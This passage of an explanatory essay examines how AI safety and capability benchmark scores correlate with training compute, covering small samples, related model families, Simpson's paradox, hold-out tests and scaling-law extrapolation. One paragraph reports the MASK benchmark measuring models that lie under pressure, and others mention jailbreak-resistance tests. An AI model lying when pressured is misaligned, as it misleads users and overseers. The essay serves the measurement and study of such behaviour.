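| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Isn't misled by altered text | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
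| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. MT-Bench's correlation with compute is almost as high, at 79.8%. Ren and colleagues infer that a benchmark with a high compute correlation mostly measures how much compute went into a model. A developer could then improve its score on such a "safety" benchmark just by training a larger model. They recommend that researchers report a capability correlation for each new safety benchmark and concentrate on problems that scaling won't solve.

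The correlations support a prediction that larger models of the same general kind will score higher on MT-Bench, but they don't establish why. A developer that can afford a large training run may also spend more on fine-tuning the model to give helpful answers, and the correlation would look the same if the fine-tuning caused most of the improvement in scores. A high correlation also doesn't mean that two quantities measure the same thing, as with Yule's marriages and death rates. The two columns of the table aren't independent evidence, because compute and capability rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 96.5% among the base models in the study.

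Later studies have used the same approach and found that the correlation with compute depends on what a benchmark measures. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by an overlapping team, separates honesty from accuracy. It pressures a model to make a false statement, asks about the same fact without pressure to find out what the model believes, and counts a lie if the statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models from five families, compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test of "truthfulness" that combined the two could therefore correlate positively or negatively with compute, depending on how much weight it gave each.

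*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split within one benchmark. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe actions in records of an AI agent's behavior. Its standard score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU accuracy across 20 models. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. By the 40% rule, R-Judge is therefore entangled with capability when scored by F1 but distinct from it when scored by specificity. F1 is also a poor measure here because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

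### What 21 models can show

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is Fisher's method, which converts r to a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

For MT-Bench, r is 0.798 and n is 21, so z is 1.09 and the 95% interval extends 1.96/√18, or 0.46, on either side. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.91. This method was designed for Pearson correlations, and a common correction for rank correlations widens the interval to about 0.51 to 0.93. With either interval, the correlation between MT-Bench scores and compute is clearly positive if the models are independent.

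The 40% threshold is much less secure. With 21 models, a correlation of exactly 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.71. A benchmark with that correlation could be unrelated to compute, or could correlate with it as strongly as typical capability benchmarks correlate with one another. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.55 would fall below the threshold in about one sample in five. The data are therefore sufficient to separate QuALITY from the jailbreak tests, but not to reliably classify benchmarks in the middle, such as AdvGLUE++, whose correlation of 0.49 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.76.

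Correlations estimated from smaller samples are much less precise. This table gives the smallest Pearson correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, and the approximate confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.80.

| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation | 95% interval for r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
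| 10 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 21 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

If two unrelated quantities each follow a normal distribution, a sample of four models is equally likely to produce any value of r between −1 and 1, so a correlation beyond 0.80 in either direction occurs 20% of the time. Rank correlations are even less informative. Four models have only 24 possible orderings, so even a perfect match between the two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08.

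*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares 160 benchmark measures with 55 categories of human ratings, using the average scores of four models. That makes 8,800 correlations, of which about 440 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no benchmark were related to any rating. Ratings for safety and for resisting adversarial prompts correlated negatively with most benchmarks. The agreement across benchmarks adds little evidence, though, because if most benchmarks rank the four models in the same order, a category that correlates negatively with one of them will correlate negatively with nearly all.

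*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that models leave out, is more open about the problem. It ranked five models by how intensively their developers had trained them for safety, and predicted that one of the benchmark's measures would follow that order. The correlation was 0.10. The paper notes that with five models, it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant even in a one-sided test. The paper also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to ignore, but the 90% interval, from −0.79 to 0.85, was too wide to establish that.

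Wang and colleagues found that a correlation disappeared when they added models. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, so models that were better at one seemed to be worse at the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what one would expect if the two measures were unrelated.

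Another of their correlations, between MMLU and R-Judge specificity, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. Fisher's interval for the first figure is 0.43 to 0.97, so sampling error does not easily explain the drop. The interval is valid only if the nine models were a random, independent sample and nobody picked out the correlation because it was striking. At least one of these conditions probably didn't hold.

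In a small sample, one unusual model can also produce most of a correlation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checks for this. In one of three test environments, the correlation between a capability score and a measure of harmful behaviour had a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.77 when the researchers resampled training seeds for each model. When they instead left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, and leaving out the weakest model, which had half a billion parameters, changed it most. The seed interval was fairly narrow because it covered only variation between runs of the same models, not the choice of models.

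### Models with a common origin

All of these intervals treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, but models can be related. Fine-tuned versions of one base model start from the same parameters. Different sizes in a family usually share data, code and the developer's habits. Distillation passes a teacher model's strengths and mistakes to its students, sometimes across companies. Even unrelated developers train on much of the same web text.

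Related models are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In an analysis of 349 models, this agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher if they shared an architecture. On another set of tests, two Meta models agreed 97% of the time, and one of them was apparently a vision version built on a closely related language model. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem may be worse among frontier models.

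*Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. Results on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. The researchers estimate that the 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure applies to combining the models' answers by majority vote, so it is the wrong sample size for a correlation with compute. Some of the agreement arises because certain questions are hard for every model, which lowers all the scores together without changing the slope of score against compute.

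For a slope, the harm depends on how compute is distributed. Suppose every family has m models. The true variance of the slope is then roughly the ordinary estimate multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ_x × ρ_e,

where ρ_x measures how similar the models in a family are in compute, and ρ_e how similar they are in their distance from the fitted line. Take families of four with ρ_e = 0.6. If each family consists of fine-tuned versions of one base model with the same recorded compute, ρ_x is 1 and the factor is 2.8, so the real standard error is about 1.7 times the reported one. If each family instead covers the whole range of compute in the study, ρ_x is about −1/3 and the factor is 0.4. The ordinary standard error is then too large, because a family's advantage raises its small and large models alike. Ten fine-tuned versions of Llama 3-70B therefore add much less to a compute study than ten sizes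 of model from a few families.

The 26 chat models in the *Safetywashing* study came from eight developers, and eight of the models were sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. These eight provide evidence about scale, but only for one developer's recipe. If the 21 models with compute figures carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval for MT-Bench would widen from 0.56–0.91 to about 0.34–0.95. The interval for MASK's honesty correlation of −0.60 is −0.80 to −0.28 if all 27 models are independent, but widens to −0.89 to 0.05, which includes zero, if they carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

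Comparing pairs of models doesn't create more data either. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) analyses 20 fine-tuned variants of one model, which form 190 pairs. Each variant appears in 19 pairs, and all the comparisons use the same test questions. The researchers therefore resampled the questions and recalculated all 190 correlations each time, instead of reporting ordinary standard errors.

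### When families and the pooled trend disagree

Family structure can also change the sign of a trend. Here is an invented example with three developers, each with three models.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Safety scores (%) | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 | 32, 30, 28 | −2 points |
| B | 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 | 50, 48, 46 | −2 points |
| C | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 | 68, 66, 64 | −2 points |

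Within each developer's models, scores fall as compute rises. But a line fitted to all nine models rises by 6.8 points per tenfold increase in compute (r = 0.84, p < 0.005). Developer C uses the most compute and also has the best safety training, so the effect of its methods looks like an effect of compute in the pooled line. A reader could spot this by comparing developers at 10^22 FLOP, where A scores 28% and B scores 50%.

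This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between family averages:

pooled slope = share within × slope within + share between × slope between,

where the shares divide up the variation in compute. In the example, 20% of the variation in compute is within families and 80% is between them. The family averages are 30%, 48% and 66%, each a factor of 100 apart in compute, so the slope between them is 9 points per tenfold increase, and 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 9 = 6.8.

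As with release date, the pooled slope still helps predict a new model's score from its compute alone, but developer B needs the slope within families to know how scaling up its own recipe would change the score.

The paradox occurs in real studies of language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examines whether similarity between two languages inside a model predicts how well training in one language carries over to the other. On a task of finding names in text, the correlation was −0.18 across 396 combinations of model and language pair, but 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 within the three individual models. AfriBERTa had by far the highest average similarity but the lowest average performance, and this difference between models made the overall correlation negative.

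In a related case, Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined measures meant to predict how well a neural network performs on new data. Measures of scale worked well when networks of different depths were pooled but could work poorly among networks of the same depth, while measures of shape showed the opposite pattern.

Linguists call this Galton's problem and have dealt with it for much longer, because languages inherit features from common ancestors. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, revisits a claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages the correlation was 0.39, with a narrow interval of 0.34 to 0.44, but it was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected with geography, accounts for the correlation.

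The same analysis also supported a second claim, that languages that rely on prefixes tend to have prepositions, while languages that rely on suffixes tend to put the equivalent words after the noun. The correlation across 422 languages was 0.79, but a model with only one level of families left it unclear whether the correlation also held within families. Jäger then used a family tree of languages, in which Spanish is closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Changes in the two features along the branches had a correlation of 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. Language models have a similar tree, and treating "Llama" as one family ignores that Llama 3.1 is closer to Llama 3 than to Llama 1.

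### Checking for family structure

The most direct check is to give each family its own constant in the regression, called a family effect or fixed effect, much as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons. The slope then comes only from comparisons between models in the same family. In the invented example it is −2, as it should be. A family contributes nothing to the slope if it has only one model or if all its models have the same compute. Measurement error in compute also distorts the slope more, as it does when a regression includes release date.

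Researchers can also examine each model family separately, but the samples are then tiny. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares the internal activity of language models with brain recordings. Because pooling families mixes up size with differences in data and architecture, the researchers repeated the analysis within two families, one of five models and one of six. Among the six Qwen2.5 models, similarity to the brain had a correlation of 0.89 with model size (p = 0.02) and 0.74 with performance on a creativity task (p = 0.09). Four of the six had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that the size correlation is sensitive to the two largest models.

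Clustered standard errors keep the pooled slope but change its estimated uncertainty. The squared standard error becomes

Σ_g [Σ_(i in g) (x_i − x̄)e_i]² / [Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²]²,

where g stands for a family, x for log compute and e for a model's distance from the line. The formula adds up the errors within a family before squaring them, so errors that point the same way count in full instead of appearing to average out. It needs many families to work, preferably several dozen. With the three families in the invented example it gives a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 from the ordinary formula. Three families can't justify that extra confidence. Even with enough families, clustered errors wouldn't reveal that the slope has the wrong sign for predicting what a developer would gain.

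Another option is to resample whole developers instead of individual models. Wang and colleagues did this for their strongest result, a capability-adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance in 19 models. Fisher's method would give an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, while resampling the eight developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. Because eight developers is still a small sample, they regard the wider interval as a description of the result's sensitivity, not as a formal test.

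A leave-one-family-out check means repeating the analysis with a different family left out each time. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, but it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in this check, so even "no relation" depended on which developers were included. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge balanced accuracy was more stable, staying between 0.66 and 0.82. The check shows whether one family is responsible for a trend, but it can miss Simpson's paradox. In the invented example, leaving out A, B or C gives slopes of 4.6, 7.4 and 4.6 points, even though the slope within every family is negative.

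The published data from the *Safetywashing* study allow a rough version of these checks for capability, using parameter count as a stand-in for compute. Among the 23 chat models that aren't mixtures of experts, parameter count and capability score have a Spearman correlation of 0.88. The correlation is 0.82 without the eight Qwen1.5 models and 0.98 within Qwen1.5 alone, so the link between size and capability in this set doesn't come from differences between developers. Each safety benchmark needs the same checks, and the results may well be less regular. In a larger set of about 40 models, Wang and colleagues found that the correlations between capability and two safety measures were positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for one measure and 0.26 for the other.

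### Predicting scores from relatedness

Developers don't always disclose which models they built on, so researchers may not know which ones to group. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from genetics to infer it. They gave models the beginnings of lines of mathematics or code and recorded the first four characters of each continuation, repeating every prompt 32 times. The prompts play the role of genes and the continuations the role of gene variants. The similarity of two models is

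S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are how often each model gives a particular continuation and the sums cover all prompts and continuations. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never overlap. With 128 prompts, this takes 4,096 short queries per model.

The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models derived from Mistral 7B, and it mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. The researchers also tried to predict scores on six benchmarks from the similarities alone, without using size or compute. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they fitted the predictions to all families but one and tested them on the remaining family. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, so relatedness accounted for nearly half of the variance between models. Within individual families it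 was 0.64, though some families had very few models.

These results show that related models aren't independent observations, because a model's similarity to other models is a strong predictor of its score. They don't show that ancestry alone determines the score, since the predictions also worked for families left out of the fit, which had no close relatives in it. Part of the similarity probably reflects capability directly, because two strong models will both continue a line of mathematics correctly and so produce the same characters. Adjusting a compute slope for similarity could therefore remove some of the effect of compute along with the effect of ancestry.

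### Wide ranges raise correlations

A correlation also depends on how varied the models are. If b is the slope, SD_x the spread of log compute and σ the typical distance of a model from the line, then

r = b × SD_x / √(b² × SD_x² + σ²).

Suppose the score rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and scores vary around that line with an SD of 10 points. If log10 compute has an SD of 1.5, the correlation r is 0.87. If the SD is 0.5, r is 0.51, and if it is 0.25, r is 0.29. The effect of compute is the same in all three cases. Adding some very small old models to a study can therefore raise the correlation without providing any new information about the models people use.

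Among the chat models in the *Safetywashing* study, which range from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, the correlation between parameters and capability is 0.88. Among the nine with at least 32 billion parameters, it is only 0.33, and with so few models the confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Llama 3-70B had the highest capability score of the nine, while the slightly larger Qwen1.5-72B had the second lowest. Size separates tiny models from large ones well, but other differences matter more among models of similar size. The same probably applies to many of the safety benchmarks, so a high correlation over the full range wouldn't imply that two leading models differ in "safety" only because of their compute.

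The range of models also affects the capability score. The first principal component captures whatever varies most among the chosen models. In a set that runs from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, that is bound to be mostly the difference between weak and strong models, so the component's 70.8% share of the variance is partly a result of the choice of models.

Epoch AI warns directly about range on a page that compares the benchmarks in its database. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, rising to 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and falling to 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI takes this agreement as a reason to summarize capability in a single index. But some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and by the table above, a correlation of 0.73 from five models isn't significant.

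Epoch AI also points out that models released far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and any reasonable benchmark would put those two and most of the models between them in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more easily from those of other tests. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench wouldn't necessarily mean that it measures something unusual.

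The correlations of two benchmarks can be compared fairly only if both use the same models, or at least models with a similar spread in compute. Slopes are better to compare, because choosing models by their compute changes r but does not change the expected slope, as long as the relation is linear. Choosing models by their score, however, biases the slope as well.

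## Testing a trend on models that were not used to fit it

In a hold-out test, researchers fit a trend to some models, use it to predict the scores of others, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. Predicting those scores accurately is harder than getting a high R², which only measures how close the trend line comes to the points used to fit it.

Suppose accuracy follows an S-curve, and models trained with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP score 17%, 31%, 50% and 69%. A straight line fitted to these four scores against the logarithm of compute has an R² above 0.99. But at 10^27 FLOP the line predicts 103%, while the S-curve reaches 92%.

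Judging the error in a hold-out test also requires a baseline. An average error of 6 points is good if scores typically rose by 20 points between the fitted models and the held-out ones. If they rose by only 5, predicting no change would have given a smaller error.

### Which models to hold out

Choosing the held-out models at random usually makes the test too easy, because many of them are closely related to models used for fitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists 633 models on a public leaderboard that were built from Llama 3 8B. If a researcher held out a random fifth of them, about 500 would remain in the fitting set, all with the same recorded compute as the held-out ones. A curve could then predict the held-out models' scores fairly well just by passing through the average score of those 500.

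If the held-out models are chosen at random, most will lie between fitted models in compute, but forecasters usually want to know about larger or later models. A more useful test holds out the models with the most compute or the latest release dates. Holding out by compute tests whether the curve has the right shape beyond the fitted range, while holding out by date tests whether the relationship still holds when training methods change.

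Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) is an early test of the first kind. It covered 36 models of 11 designs, adjusted each model's compute for its balance of size and training data, and held out the models with the most compute. An S-curve fitted to the remaining models predicted overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, with an average error of 6 percentage points across one order of magnitude of compute. The error grew as the predictions extended further. Individual tasks were harder to predict than overall scores, and sharp rises were difficult to predict when all the fitted models scored poorly.

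### Observational scaling laws

Pooling models from many developers provides more data points for fitting a trend, but compute isn't directly comparable across developers. Microsoft's phi-1.5 scored 34% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, after training with about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, while Llama 2 70B scored 30% with roughly 700 times as much compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way around this. They assumed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that a given level of capability leads to the same performance on other tasks in every family. For model m in family f,

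S_m = θ_f × log C_m + ν_f,

log-odds of an error = β · S_m + α.

Here S_m is a short list of numbers describing the model's capabilities, and C_m is its training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe the family's efficiency. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family.

The researchers estimated S_m from eight standard benchmarks, using 77 base models from 21 families. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within families, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. Many families have only two to four model sizes, so agreement across families is better evidence than any single R².

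They also converted capability into units of compute. If P = β · S_m + α, and a line P = w × log C + b fits the Llama 2 family, then any model's equivalent compute is

log C̄ = (P − b) / w.

Each model gets a compute estimate equal to what a Llama 2 model would need to match its performance. A model that performs like Llama 2 70B therefore gets about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, however much compute its developer used.

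For the main hold-out test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier research had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. The law predicted the rise in scores well, with much smaller errors than predictions from compute alone. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the fitted models already had nearly perfect scores.

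A second test concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. When fitted to models that scored at least 10 points lower than GPT-4, the law accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the first test because it held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. Choosing settings this way lets information from the held-out models leak into the method. They guarded against this by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions were mostly accurate. They were somewhat off for grade-school mathematics when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but still better than predictions from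 compute.

However, the law predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. The results are good evidence that capabilities rise together across benchmarks, but they don't show what a developer would achieve with ten times the compute.

### Later tests of the approach

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether forecasters could predict a new model's performance without using any of its scores. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first principal component or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers,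 and used it to predict the benchmark score. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, those that no model with an earlier release date or less compute had beaten.

| Intermediate step | Error starting from compute (points) | Error starting from release date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

All four linear fits of a capability measure against compute or date had an R² above 0.91, but the final errors of the methods that used these fits ranged from 8 to 20 points. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each group had few frontier models.

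Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, as it had been for time horizons, but it works only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all the models, including small recent ones, the error was 14.6 points using release date and 10.2 using compute. It fell to 6.8 when they used the models' own scores on other benchmarks, which agrees with what Ruan and colleagues had found.

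Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the principal components largely stand in for model size and fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns held out benchmarks instead of models. An alternative method, which estimated capabilities from model size and allowed for measurement error in the scores, predicted the held-out benchmarks better. Zhang and colleagues found that only the first component clearly rose with compute in their data, while the best values of the second and third hardly changed.

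Observational scaling laws also need a nearly complete set of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a collection of results in which 76.7% of the scores were missing and some benchmarks had scores for only two models. The researchers had to estimate the missing scores before they could apply the method.

### The best scores at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues used a much larger collection of about 7,000 evaluated models to estimate what a developer could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods. They estimated the score that 98% of models with that much compute fall below.

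They preferred this to the highest score because a single outlier can determine the highest score. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The highest score also tends to rise as more people fine-tune a model, even if their methods don't improve.

The fitted curve is

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

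where q is the boundary score, z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and y₀, L, a and b are constants for each benchmark. To make the curve follow the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalizes a model above it 49 times as heavily as one equally far below. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on the next period. The coverage error is the share of new models below the curve minus the intended 98%. This error stayed within 2 percentage points of zero on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

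That standard is looser than it sounds, because a curve meets it as long as no more than twice the intended number of models are above the curve. Out of 1,000 new models, 20 should be above it, and an error of −2 points means that 40 are. The error can never exceed +2 points, because no more than 100% of models can be below the curve. A flat line, which does not vary with compute, had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so knowing the compute helped moderately.

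The test also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows whether the boundary lasted, but not whether it extends to larger models. Many of the new models also shared a base model with old ones. Counting only base models with at least ten derived models in a period, 57% of the second period's models had a base that was also counted in the first period. By the last period, 89% had a base that was counted in the period before. The boundaries may have been stable partly because new fine-tuned versions of a model rarely beat the best old ones by much.

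A further test, on about 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, is more convincing. Some of these models came out after the leaderboard closed in March 2025 and used new base models such as Qwen3. The old boundaries still held on most benchmarks.

Mathematics was the main exception. More new models than expected scored above the MATH Level 5 boundary in the earliest comparison, and the boundary rose again among the newly evaluated models, mostly at high compute. A separate analysis by parameter count estimates that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro boundary could rise for models of a given size while staying stable for a given amount of compute because developers trained later models of the same size on more text, which used more compute.

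### Predictable scores and unpredictable gains

A trend can predict how well a model will do on a task without predicting how much better it will do than a smaller model. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, tested this with published results for Google's and DeepMind's models. It compared each task's gain from the small to the medium model with its gain from the medium to the large model. If some tasks benefit more from scale than others, the two gains should correlate.

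A model's gains on individual tasks from one increase in size hardly predicted its gains from the next. For Google's PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation across tasks in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. The correlation was also close to zero for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and it was negative among the smallest Gopher models.

Commenters replied that scores on individual tasks are very noisy, since many tasks have only about 100 questions. The author answered that noise should make the correlation between successive gains negative, because a lucky score for the medium model raises the first gain and lowers the second (regression to the mean). Real differences between tasks would raise the correlation, but the author thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time.

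In fact they don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps, and each score has an independent error. Then the expected correlation between the measured gains is

r = (V_g − V_e) / (V_g + 2V_e),

where V_g is the variance of the true gains across tasks and V_e is the variance of the errors. If the errors have half the variance of the gains, r is 0.25. If they have twice the variance, r is −0.2. With about 60 tasks, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.25 in either direction to be significant, so anything in this range could pass for zero. When there are no real differences between tasks, r is −0.5, which fits the negative result for the smallest models, whose scores were close to guessing.

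The repeated near-zero results are also less independent than they seem. One commenter pointed out that 62 tasks tested on the same pair of models are closer to one observation than to 62, because retraining either model would change many of the scores together.

None of this rules out the author's explanation that gains really are unpredictable. Tasks may also follow S-curves, so a task that has just improved a lot may have little room left, while one that has not improved may be about to improve quickly. Converting the Gopher scores to log-odds should reduce this problem, but the correlation remained at zero. Testing several training runs of each size, with more questions per task, would show how much of the result is noise.

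Under the same assumptions, scores can still be highly predictable. If task difficulty has an SD of 15 points, and the true gains and the errors each have an SD of 5, then the gains have an expected correlation of zero, but scores for the medium and large models correlate at about 0.89. A high correlation between scores therefore does not mean that we can predict which tasks the next model will improve on most.

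Using more than three models makes it easier to predict performance on individual tasks. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI predicted this performance better than chance and better than each task's past average. It suggested that earlier analyses had found no pattern because they used so few models.

### How extrapolation magnifies sampling error

Even if a trend has the right shape, predictions become less certain further from the data. For a straight line fitted to n independent models, the standard error of the predicted average score at log compute x* is

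σ × √[1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²],

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line. In Epoch's earlier snapshot of 20 GPQA scores, σ is about 8 points and log compute has an SD of 0.60. The standard error is 1.8 points at the average compute, but about 9 points three orders of magnitude above it. The 95% interval there extends almost 20 points either way.

Scaling laws for loss have an additional problem, because small models provide little evidence of E, the loss remaining at unlimited scale. Consider two laws, with N in millions of parameters:

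L = 1.8 + 2.2 × (N/4)^−0.25,

L = 1.0 + 3.0 × (N/4)^−0.17.

They differ by at most 0.02 between 4 and 34 million parameters, by 0.10 at 268 million, and by about 0.32 at 10 billion.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated the same scaling law several times, each time from a separate sample of 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart at larger model sizes, because the estimates of the remaining loss varied widely.

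The assumption about remaining loss affected a comparison between two transformer designs that normalize signals at different points in the network. When the researchers gave each design its own remaining loss, the fitted trends predicted that the older design would overtake the newer one at sizes larger than any they had trained. When they assumed the same remaining loss for both, the newer design stayed ahead. They put more trust in the predictions for sizes close to those they had trained, which favoured the newer design.

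Poor tuning can bias a fitted trend, and more runs tuned the same way won't remove the bias. In one study, researchers tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. They found no reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. Small models needed the most careful tuning. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If researchers try only a few combinations at every size, the small models will probably fall furthest short of their best loss. The fitted curve will then be too steep and its extrapolation too optimistic.

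Lourie and colleagues accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model when they tuned thoroughly and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. Longer extrapolations can also work. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for particle physics models, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The law predicted the losses of five later models, the largest with 113 times as much compute, to within 1%. The researchers fitted ten levels of compute and kept the best of several runs for each combination of compute and model size. They also had the advantage of predicting loss for a single training recipe.

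### When reasoning models changed the trend

More data and better tuning don't protect a forecast if developers start training models differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined one such change, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability, plotted against release date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier models, predicted the capabilities of later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

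Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score). Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted the scores nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate.

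A single line fitted to all the models can fit well even when the trend has a break like this. Suppose the best score on some index starts at 0 and rises 10 points a year for two years. Reasoning models then appear on a line that starts 10 points higher, at 30, and rises 25 points a year. A single line fitted to half-yearly scores from the first three years has an R² of 0.90, but it predicts a score of about 66 at the end of the fourth year, when reasoning models reach 80.

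The same break affects trends in compute. Reasoning training can raise a score by far more than expected from its small share of training compute, as it did for o1-high. A curve fitted to non-reasoning models will therefore underestimate the scores of reasoning models, even if it passed every earlier hold-out test.

Separate lines are easier to choose in hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit, and would have had to wait for several before estimating a new slope. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation at test time over the same few months, so the break can't be attributed to either change alone.

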